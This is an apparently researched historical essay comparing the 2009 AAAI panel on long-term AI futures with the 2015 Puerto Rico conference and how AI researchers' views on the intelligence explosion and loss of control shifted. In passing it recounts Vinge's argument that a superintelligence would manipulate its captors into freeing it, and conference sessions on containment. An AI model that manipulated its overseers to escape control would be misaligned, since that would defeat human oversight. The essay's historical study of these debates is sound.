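# The 2009 AAAI Asilomar Panel and the 2015 Puerto Rico Conference: What Changed Among AI Researchers

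## The two meetings and how they can be compared

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) discussed the long-term consequences of their field on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which worked in 2008 and 2009, and at the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. In 2009 the panel's chairs reported overall skepticism that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Within a week of the 2015 conference, a number of leading researchers had signed an open letter that called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The difference between the two documents may be due partly to a change of opinion in the profession and partly to who attended each meeting and what the organisers asked them to endorse.

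Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls it as a one-year study. AAAI lists twenty-five panelists, including the two chairs, and three working groups: one on the pace of progress and questions of control, one on disruptive advances and their timing, and one on ethics and law. The members talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar, a conference site in Pacific Grove, California. Their published findings fill a few pages. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, called their text an interim report and noted that the final one had yet to appear. AAAI's page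 on the panel still has only that report, a set of briefing slides and a newspaper article.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that focuses on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the Puerto Rico conference. The meeting, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded the press and shared no talks or remarks without the speaker's permission, so the public record of the discussion is thin. The meeting produced an open letter of about a page and an accompanying research priorities document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted the latter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with input from attendees.

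### The terms in dispute

In its instructions to the panel, AAAI mentioned the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge as sources of the more dramatic expectations about AI.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good proposed the *intelligence explosion*, the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same, until human intelligence was far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep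 it under control.

Vinge contributed the idea of the *singularity*, a point after which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. His singularity is a broader idea than Good's explosion because it could come from large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind, as well as from a thinking computer. By 2009 "singularity" had become the popular name for the whole subject. Horvitz and Selman associated it mainly with the utopian forecasts of the author Ray Kurzweil.

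A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Good's older term "ultraintelligent machine" means much the same thing. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Vinge believed that a superintelligence would lead to loss of control almost automatically. He argued that a person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

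These ideas are separable, since a researcher can think an intelligence explosion is fanciful and still worry that people will lose control of a particular machine. Russell and colleagues listed control among both their short-term and long-term problems, with self-driving vehicles and weapons platforms as examples. They summarized it as a designer's question: if I built the system wrong, can I fix it?

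The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also changed slightly between the two meetings. Horvitz and Selman described it as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves, and did not mention speed. Russell and colleagues wrote of "rapid, sustained self-improvement". Someone skeptical of the rapid version might not object to the slow one. Some of the 2009 panelists had asked for a better definition.

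### Three meetings at Asilomar

The name "Asilomar" causes confusion because three well-known meetings about scientists' responsibilities took place there, and the Puerto Rico conference was not one of them.

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the then-new ability to modify genetic material. A moratorium had recently halted some of the research. The AAAI panel met at the same site in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman said they chose it mainly because it is a pleasant place to think, and partly because of its association with the 1975 meeting. They hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. They insisted that the resemblance went no further, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI had made steady progress that its own practitioners openly found somewhat disappointing.

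Selman returned to the parallel with 1975 in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of his Puerto Rico talk. He pointed out that the experiments of that time carried immediate risks for researchers and the public, and that physical containment did much to reduce those risks, but AI has no comparable safeguard. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which already existed.

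The third meeting was FLI's Beneficial AI conference of January 2017, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, introduced it as the sequel to Puerto Rico. Horvitz and Selman sat on its scientific committee, which makes it even easier to confuse with their 2009 panel. The two are also easy to confuse because the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) uses an informal name for the 2009 study, the "AAAI Asilomar Study".

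### Timeline, 2008 to January 2015

- 2008: Horvitz, as AAAI president, commissions the panel.
- 21–22 February 2009: the panel meets at Asilomar. (The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence later remembered a three-day meeting; these are the dates that AAAI gives.)
- 15 July 2009: the chairs and six panelists present highlights to the field's main international conference, in Pasadena, in a session that the programme lists as IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).
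- August 2009: the chairs publish the interim report.
- 2012: the report reappears as a chapter, Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.
- 2014: FLI begins work. In the autumn the One Hundred Year Study starts at Stanford University, a recurring review of AI that takes the 2009 panel as its model.
- 2–5 January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference.
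- 11 January 2015: the open letter becomes public. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge counted over 70 signers that day, in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

Galef (2015) announced the open letter on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) site on 11 January 2015, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. FLI's current page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, which can mislead readers about when the letter appeared.

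### Why one event cannot be subtracted from the other

The two events differed in more than their date, so the differences between the 2009 report and the 2015 letter can't simply be read as a shift in opinion.

The president of a scientific society called the panel, whereas FLI, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, stood outside the institutions of AI research. Of its founders, Max Tegmark, the contact for the letter, is a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, whose money paid for at least part of the conference, is better known as a founder of Skype. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, also credits CSER, which Tallinn helped to found, as a joint organiser. The conference still had ties to AI research institutions. Horvitz and Selman both served on its eleven-member scientific committee, along with the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence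 and three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

The two meetings differed more in whom they invited. Horvitz and Selman described their panelists as leading AI researchers, well known for work on theory and practice. FLI also invited many such researchers, along with economists, lawyers, philosophers, entrepreneurs and some of the writers whose fears the 2009 panel had weighed. Vinge, whose work AAAI had pointed its panelists to in 2009, sat on a discussion panel in San Juan with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Selman recalled that at the time of the AAAI study, the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the participants as alarmist. The presence of these outsiders would probably have made the 2015 meeting sound more worried than the panel even if no AI researcher there had changed their views since 2009.

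The two groups also had different tasks. AAAI wanted the panel to review public concerns about AI and respond to them, separating "the myths and potential realities". FLI wanted its guests to identify promising directions for research. A person could consistently tell the first group that a danger is unlikely and the second that it deserves study. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher put the chance of an intelligence explosion at two per cent in both years. She could have counted as a skeptic in 2009 and still have honestly signed the letter in 2015. Russell and colleagues appealed to such readers by arguing that the probability of success in building very capable AI need not be high to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a homeowner need not expect a fire to justify buying insurance.

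Individual opinions are hard to trace in both published texts, for different reasons. Horvitz and Selman wrote on behalf of the whole panel, using phrases such as "overall skepticism" and "some panelists" without identifying the people they meant. A reader cannot tell from the report alone whether any member dissented. The letter is hundreds of words long and names thousands of signers, but none of them had to state a probability, and the text does not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Those topics appear only in the longer document, which has three named authors.

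Selman told the San Juan audience that sentiment had shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers" in the five years since the panel. He helped to run both events, so few people were better placed to notice. But he was speaking at a conference on the subject that he had helped to organise, and his slides contain no count or survey. His testimony is a good reason to look for a change of belief, but it does not establish how large or widespread the change was.

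### Comparisons that hold something fixed

A better method is to hold one thing constant at a time. The existing evidence allows three such comparisons, each with a different weakness.

The interim report and the research priorities document both cover privacy, legal liability, hostile uses of AI, the verification of complex systems, the handover between machine and human control, and the intelligence explosion. Comparing them topic by topic therefore shows what the later document added or dropped. Russell and colleagues called their document "a natural continuation" of efforts such as the 2009 panel and reproduced part of the interim report's passage on the intelligence explosion. However, five people in all wrote the two texts, and Horvitz and Selman also gave feedback on the later one. The comparison shows a change in the advice that a small, connected group chose to publish, which may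 or may not reflect what their colleagues believed.

Comparing the same people at both dates avoids mistaking a difference in who was invited for a change in opinion. AI Magazine, which AAAI publishes, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the early signatories in the order they signed. A reader can check those names against AAAI's list of twenty-five panelists. Horvitz and Selman, who were both on the panel, are the third and fourth signatories. A match shows that a panelist later endorsed the letter, but it shows a change of mind only if the letter contains something that person would have refused to endorse in 2009, and the panel had already favoured more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. A missing name is even weaker evidence, because the person may have disagreed or may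 never have seen the letter in its first days. Where they exist, individual statements from before and after would be stronger evidence than signatures.

*Surveys of the wider field* reach researchers whom neither AAAI nor FLI invited. If similar samples answer the same question in different years, a difference in their answers is hard to attribute to an organiser. The available surveys fall short of that ideal, and some of the best-known questions ask when AI might match people, not whether people might lose control of it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises surveys organised by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person within 10 to 40 years. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, and a respondent could expect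 it soon without expecting anyone to lose control. Müller and Bostrom also had their own views on the matter, and both appear among the early signatories.

Another problem with surveys is deciding who belongs to the field. "Mainstream AI researchers" is a useful label only if it means people whom the field's own institutions recognise: officers and fellows of its societies, professors, heads of industrial laboratories, and authors at its main conferences. By that standard, the views of Tom Dietterich, a 2009 panelist who was president of AAAI when he signed the letter, are evidence about mainstream opinion, while those of Elon Musk, who also signed it, are not.

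## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and its interim report

Eric Horvitz commissioned the panel as a "largely field-internal reflection" on the state of AI, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). Barbara Grosz of Harvard University and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin both served on the panel, so their account is first-hand, although they wrote it nine years later. Horvitz wanted AI researchers to discuss among themselves where their work might lead, which helps explain who sat on the panel and why its report reads as it does.

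### The terms of reference

AAAI asked the panelists to consider what successes AI might achieve and when. They were to review expectations about increasingly competent machines, including the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities in some respects or surpass people in others. AAAI also asked them to examine economic, legal and ethical consequences, and how people's relationship with computers might change.

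In the panel's mandate, AAAI explicitly asked for "a review and response to concerns" that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences and, more broadly, that AI could fundamentally change the world. Loss of control was therefore on the agenda from the start, before any journalist wrote about the panel. The mandate mentions the writings of Good and Vinge alongside popular films about machines that escape control and the "Laws of Robotics", the rules of conduct that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. AAAI also considered public anxiety a reason for the study in its own right, and thought researchers should spend more time on these fears whether or not they were justified.

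AAAI also asked the panel to consider steps that researchers could take in advance, the value of guidelines for AI research, and policies that might constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. Grosz and Stone mention policies and guidelines in their summary of the charge, but not loss of control. They may have left it out because their column was short, or because the topic was less important to them.

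### The panelists and their three groups

A group photograph from the Asilomar meeting shows nineteen of the twenty-five panelists on AAAI's list. They include Horvitz, Selman and the leaders of the three focus groups, David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz. The others are Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. The six missing from the photograph are Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone. They may have contributed only to the months of email and phone discussion before the meeting, although their absence from the photograph is weak evidence that they did not attend.

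Six of the panel's members, all with university posts, joined the chairs in July 2009 to brief IJCAI, the field's main international conference. IJCAI lists them as Dietterich of Oregon State University, Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Parkes of Harvard, Rissland of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Tambe of the University of Southern California and Waltz of Columbia.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Three days after the first newspaper story, they remarked in a blog post, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), that no members of the machine ethics community had been at the event. They had an obvious interest, since this was their own field, but the list of panelists supports their remark. The panel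 also included none of the writers whose forecasts AAAI had asked it to assess, such as Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. The panelists read arguments for an intelligence explosion, but nobody publicly associated with those arguments was there to answer objections.

AAAI names the chair of each focus group but not its members, and the groups' titles changed between AAAI's list and the interim report.

| Title on AAAI's list | Chair | Title in the interim report |
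|---|---|---|
| Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | David McAllester | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Milind Tambe | Shorter-Term Challenges |
| Ethical and Legal Challenges | David Waltz | Ethical and Legal Issues |

The second change matters most, because a group on the nature and timing of disruptive advances would presumably have discussed when such advances might arrive. The corresponding pages of the report deal with privacy, security and cooperation between people and machines, and contain no dates. The conference programme still used the older titles in July 2009, so the change came late. The group may have turned to nearer-term problems, or the chairs may have written up only that part of its work. The published findings include no forecast of when machines might match people, although AAAI had put "nature and timing" near the top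 of its instructions.

The first group's title also no longer included the word "Guidelines". The chairs recorded that panelists had reviewed efforts to write principles for autonomous systems, but did not propose any guidelines for research or say whether the field needed them.

### Findings on the intelligence explosion and control

Horvitz and Selman began the interim report by describing the panel's enthusiasm. The panelists expected AI to do a great deal of good in healthcare, transportation, education, commerce, information retrieval and science. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) also recalled a mood of optimism at Asilomar.

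McAllester's group, which took up the fears, observed that the general public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook the many opportunities and problems of ordinary applications. The chairs divided the radical expectations into utopia and catastrophe, citing Kurzweil as an example of the first and popular novels and films about robots that escape control as examples of the second. They thought both kinds of story frightened people because both involved radical change, often through people losing control of machines they had made.

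The interim report does not mention Good or Vinge. The chairs wrote that participants had reviewed "prior writings and thinking" on the intelligence explosion, without saying which. Readers new to the subject would have learned from the report that novelists and futurists worried about AI, but not that Good, a statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, had set out a short argument for the explosion in 1965.

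The chairs' central finding was that the panelists were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The word "large-scale" leaves room for smaller failures, which the chairs address next. The panelists still shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying "the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes.

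Verifying a program means showing that its behaviour stays within stated limits. Testing covers only the situations the testers thought to try, while verification aims to cover every situation that a description of the system and its surroundings allows, for example by mathematical proof. This is harder when a system learns or works in surroundings that nobody can describe completely. Horvitz later named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as possible tools. He recalled that the panel had reviewed existing methods that one might regard as modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws. The panelists' interest in control was therefore partly technical, even though they doubted the dramatic scenarios.

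Some panelists also proposed research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. Presumably a machine that improves its own design over an afternoon would belong to a different class from an industry whose computers help engineers design slightly better computers every few years. Horvitz and Selman expected such work to clarify how likely each variant was, what risks it carried and how it might turn out.

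The group also suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing with them "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It recommended explaining how AI could improve people's lives and turning attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

The last two recommendations were in tension. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was premature to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The recommendations were not strictly contradictory, since a person can be fairly sure that something is improbable and still want a better estimate, and the panelists who asked for the research may not have been those who favoured the reassurance. But the chairs did not explain how they reconciled the two, and their critics later quoted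 the reassurance without the call for research.

### Shorter-term, ethical and legal concerns

The other two groups produced most of the specific suggestions. Tambe's group looked for what the chairs called "rough edges", places where AI research might cause friction with society.

The group wanted researchers to redouble their work on AI methods that protect people's privacy while still allowing organisations to personalize their services. Panelists also discussed systems that would complement human skills and pass control smoothly between automated reasoning and a human operator. To do that well, a machine would need to explain its reasoning, its goals and how uncertain it was. Horvitz later cited China Airlines flight 006 as an example of the trouble that can arise when control passes between automation and people, even with traditional control systems.

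The group's most detailed warning was about hostile uses. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, described malware that could learn about a person or organisation over a long period, from a growing number of information channels, and then secretly take damaging action. Individuals, organisations or hostile governments might use it. The chairs knew of no such use yet, but reported a shared sense that it would be wise to start research on security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

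The panel thus accepted precaution as a reason for research, recommending work on criminal AI without requiring an incident or even a high probability of one. It also recommended some research on large-scale loss of control, but alongside efforts to reassure the public. This may be because the panelists could see each step from existing malware to smarter malware, since their own laboratories already had the necessary techniques, but could not trace a comparable path from the AI of 2009 to a machine that escaped human control.

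Waltz's group dealt with systems that might make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or targeting weapons. It asked whether existing law could assign liability when an autonomous system did something damaging that nobody had foreseen. It also considered how people respond to machines that look and behave like humans, such as a robot that appears to care about a patient but has no feelings. The group saw value in bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which partly concedes Wallach and Allen's point about the panel's own membership.

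### The reasons behind the skepticism

Horvitz and Selman did not give an argument against the intelligence explosion. They came closest when they contrasted the urgent problem facing molecular biologists in 1975 with the "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" of AI.

This is a reason to expect advanced AI later rather than sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once such AI existed. Good's argument applies only once a machine is better than people at designing machines, and decades of slow progress before that point are compatible with very fast progress after it. To reject the explosion itself, the panel would have needed a different kind of argument, such as that each improvement in intelligence would be harder to find than the last, or that experiments and manufacturing would hold the process back however clever the designer was. Panelists may have discussed such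 arguments, but the interim report contains none.

The chairs also listed several developments that pointed the other way. AI methods were improving, and companies were deploying real applications at an accelerating rate, some of them on a large scale. People were relying more on automation. Software toolkits were about to make sophisticated methods available to developers well outside the research community. These trends bear on control because they mean more people using more AI systems, though they do not directly make an intelligence explosion more likely. Horvitz and Selman used them to show that the study was worthwhile, but did not discuss whether they should also make anyone less comfortable.

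Public alarm was another reason for the study. The chairs reported that some panelists saw a sense of urgency among non-experts at the time, and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Selman later summarized the general sentiment as support for careful study without much urgency about immediate action.

The report also gives no probability or time period for the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes. A panelist who gave an intelligence explosion a one per cent chance by 2030 and a sixty per cent chance by 2100 (the figures are invented) could have accepted the phrase for the earlier date and rejected it for the later one. The chairs did not take a position on human-level AI either, although AAAI had asked about it. They were skeptical about what might follow from very capable machines but left open whether anyone would build them.

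### How far the report spoke for its members

The chairs chose different words for how widely the panelists held each view.

| Finding | Who held it, in the report's words |
|---|---|
| Skepticism about the views of futurists and science fiction authors | "The panel of experts", "overall" |
| Skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and large-scale loss of control | "Overall skepticism", with no group named |
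| Need for research on verifying complex systems | "A shared sense" |
| Need for research to define "intelligence explosion" | "Some panelists" |
| Advice to tell outsiders that radical outcomes are unlikely | "The group" |
| Need for vigilance about hostile uses | "A shared sense" |

"Overall" normally describes a balance of opinion and leaves room for exceptions. "The group" is ambiguous, but it probably means McAllester's subgroup and not all twenty-five panelists, because the phrase comes in the part of the report about that subgroup. Later critics attributed the advice to the panel as a whole.

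McAllester himself is the best-documented exception. He was a professor and the chief academic officer at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, credits him with over a hundred publications and a fellowship of AAAI. In late July 2009, shortly before the interim report came out, he discussed the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow (2009) wrote in *The Singularity* that McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

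McAllester expected two milestones. He called the first "operational sentience", by which he meant that people could easily converse with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same again, as in Good's intelligence explosion. McAllester believed that computers would need this chain reaction before they could do everything humans can do, whereas Good had placed it after machines overtook people.

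After the report appeared, a reader emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the scientists' rationale with the public. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally did not think anyone should rule out an AI chain reaction within the next few decades. He added that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

His reply is better evidence of a skeptical majority than the chairs' own statement, because he disagreed with the wording yet confirmed that many of his colleagues had backed it. But it also undermines the report, which gives no sign that the person who led the discussion of control did not share the conclusion readers associate with his group. He disagreed about the chance of an explosion, but he did not say in either of these statements that people would lose control of the machines. This evidence does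 not show him to be an early voice of alarm, since he was looking forward to the chain reaction.

Horvitz was also less certain than the report. In a later radio interview, he doubted that the virtual receptionists of the time could lead to anything that took over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. When the interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, that there had been a mix of views, and that he had "mixed feelings" himself. His comparison was an objection to the idea that existing systems could become dangerous without further invention, which leaves open whether engineers might eventually build dangerous ones.

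Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, told the *New York Times* that the February meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned about advanced technology, were far off. He left wanting to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of data organisations collect about people's lives. The meeting seems to have moved him towards the concerns of the second focus group, though nothing in his remarks suggests that he had accepted Joy's or Kurzweil's forecasts.

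These three of the twenty-five members are not a random sample, because people with unusual opinions are more likely to attract questions and to leave a record of their answers. The chairs' word "overall" probably means that most panelists were skeptical, though at least one firmly disagreed and a chairman was unsure.

### The newspaper story and the report

The public first heard of the panel mainly through the press. On Horvitz's website, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", published in the *New York Times* on 25 July 2009, and "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", published in *New Scientist* two days later. The interim report did not appear until August, so for a week or more the public had to rely largely on journalists for the panel's conclusions.

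The headline of John Markoff's *Times* story suggests that the panelists feared superhuman machines, and the article described the ideas of Good, Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil. Markoff's account of the panel's discussions was more practical. He wrote that the panelists had paid particular attention to the danger that criminals would exploit AI systems as soon as they were available, and had also considered threats to jobs, with self-driving cars as an example. He reported that Horvitz believed computer scientists must respond to the notions of superintelligent machines and AI systems run amok, which does not imply that Horvitz shared the fear.

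Markoff's article left readers with very different impressions. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists well and considered them reasonable people, thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". In the same post, he reported McAllester's confidence that the singularity would come. The blogger JGF (2009), in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, got the impression that the meeting had concentrated on near-term issues and thought it did not sound very interesting. Two weeks later, he copied the terms of reference from AAAI's website and changed his mind. He found the official mission "more ambitious" than the article had led him to believe, and he was impressed that AAAI was taking the subject seriously.

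JGF had assumed that Markoff found the history of the intelligence explosion on Wikipedia, but Markoff said in the comments that it came from his interview with Horvitz. The panel's chairman had therefore supplied the most dramatic background in the story, though his report a few weeks later did not mention Good.

The story and the interim report agree more than their tone suggests. Both contain the warning about criminal uses of AI, and Mitchell's worry about personal data matches the report's coverage of privacy. They differ on superintelligence and employment. According to the headline, scientists worry that machines may outsmart people, but Horvitz and Selman wrote of scientists' "overall comfort" about such outcomes. The panelists may well have been worried about criminals and comfortable about superintelligence. If so, the headline attached the worry to the wrong subject. Markoff also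 reported a discussion of jobs, and AAAI had asked about socioeconomic effects, but the interim report does not mention employment.

Horvitz and Selman may have written the advice on reassuring the public partly to answer this coverage. The timing allows it, but they did not mention the *Times* or *New Scientist*, and responding to public anxieties had been part of the mandate long before either article appeared.

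### Replies from 2009 to 2012

Most of the objections that followed were about the reassurance. Fortnow, however, agreed with the skeptical conclusion, but for a reason the panel had not given. He pointed out that McAllester's case assumed that humans are just fancy computers. Fortnow believed that people think in ways computers never can, and that "we are more than Turing machines". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do, so Fortnow's claim would rule out a computer that equals people in every respect. Several of his readers asked how people exceed the model and whether he could state the claim more formally.

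The following year, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued from the opposite premise in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010). He wrote that neuroscience shows that the mind has a physical basis, and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. He expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born. He quoted the panel's advice on outreach as an example of experts calming a public that he thought should be debating the subject.

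Hibbard, however, conceded the point on which the panel had been most skeptical, writing that people might not have to fear losing control of machines. He agreed with the panel that machines would serve humans, but worried that they would not serve all humans. He predicted mass unemployment, invasion of privacy, unstable financial markets, and robot armies that would keep dictators in power. In the longer run he feared a society in which the rich could buy larger minds and use them to become richer still. The second focus group had discussed some similar problems under privacy and hostile governments. Hibbard disagreed with the panel mainly about scale, since he thought such problems would require a new social contract and the panel had proposed research programmes.

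The interim report reappeared in 2012 as Horvitz and Selman's chapter in the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, with two short replies. In one, the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel argued that the report reflected the field's disappointment. He wrote that AI had not had the breakthrough people expected, and that without one, researchers naturally think of AI in terms of the narrow systems they already have. He thought a breakthrough might still come in the not so distant future, and that the most promising source was the study of the brain. It had already inspired "deep machine learning", he noted, which processes perception in layers somewhat as the neocortex does.

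This answers the argument from pace, because if progress depends on occasional breakthroughs, a disappointing decade is little evidence about the next one. Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and then ask how much time people would have before they could no longer control the machines' development, how to keep the technology from adversaries, and whether a conflict of interests with the machines could end in disaster. He did not claim to know that a breakthrough was near, and he gave no probability for a catastrophe, but he warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

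Vinge was much milder and began with the points in the report that he especially agreed with. He considered explicit AI research only part of a very large human undertaking, because demand for better computing and automation was coming from almost all directions. He thought the most important measures for a good outcome were better collaboration between people and machines and continued conversation about the subject. He saw the singularity as very different from climate change, because discussions of the singularity were only partly about avoiding disaster. He expected more and more people to become involved, mostly for happy reasons.

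He did not respond to the panel's skepticism about the singularity, the idea he had made famous, or repeat the view from his 1993 essay that a superintelligence would escape its makers almost automatically. Although he was one of the panel's intended targets, he agreed with much of what it said. The sharper warning in the volume came from a working AI researcher whom AAAI had not included on the panel.

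### The final report

JGF understood from the *Times* story that the panel's report would come out late in 2009. In the 2012 reprint, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page on the panel, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, still has only the interim text, so the panel apparently never published a final report.

The lack of a full report matters most for the panel's conclusion about the intelligence explosion, which is its most quoted finding. McAllester's group had wanted scientists to share the reasons for their comfort, and a full report was the natural place to do so. Without one, later readers could not check whether the panelists had found a flaw in Good's argument or had thought the subject too remote to worry about.

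## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

The AAAI panel left almost no record of its members' arguments, but thirteen of the seventeen speakers at the Puerto Rico conference allowed the organisers to publish their slides or scripts. The speakers disagreed more than a reader would guess from the letter that came out of the meeting.

### Organisers, money and privacy

The conference was the first held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). The seven local organizers included FLI founders Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. The scientific committee had much more standing in AI. Besides the two chairs of the 2009 panel, its eleven members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who together wrote the field's standard textbook. Only Tegmark and the MIT economist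 Erik Brynjolfsson came from outside AI research and the AI industry.

The Future of Life Institute credits Jaan Tallinn, CSER and itself with the conference's funding and organisational support. Tallinn had co-founded both institutions, gave money to others in the field, and had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious. About two dozen of the other participants worked for, or had founded, organisations that he had helped to start or finance. In his talk, Tallinn called his approach to companies "invest-to-be-heard", because buying a stake allowed him to hang around the office kitchen and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. He also described DeepMind as "instrumental" in organising the conference.

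The organisers kept the meeting private until it was over and barred the press to encourage candid discussion. They also required each speaker's permission before anyone repeated their remarks, which was stricter than the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. After the alarming headline about the 2009 panel, a researcher might well have spoken more freely with no reporter in the room. The drawback is that the panel discussions, where skeptics would have had the best chance to object, remain unpublished.

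### The programme

On the first morning, 3 January, there was one review talk on each of the conference's four themes: Ryan Calo on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session, with a few talks of about twenty minutes followed by a panel. On the first two days, the organisers set aside more than two hours after lunch for what they called "free play/breakout sessions on the beach".

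The economics session was about how to gain the benefits of AI while limiting the damage to the labour market. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, gave the talks. Employment took up a quarter of the programme in 2015, whereas the 2009 interim report had not mentioned it.

On the morning of 4 January, participants discussed whether human-level AI would happen, when, and by what route, such as engineering or whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software). They heard from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2009 panel. The organisers asked everyone to save questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon.

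The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its listed questions were mostly conditional, asking what the likely outcomes would be if an explosion happened and what people could do now to improve them. The organisers also asked about containment and "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. A skeptic could have answered most of these questions without conceding that an explosion was likely. Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and the panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

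All seven people listed for that day's morning session were AI researchers, but only three of the eight listed for the afternoon were (Selman, Legg and Shanahan). The organisers thus relied on AI researchers to discuss whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and drew more on outsiders to discuss what would follow.

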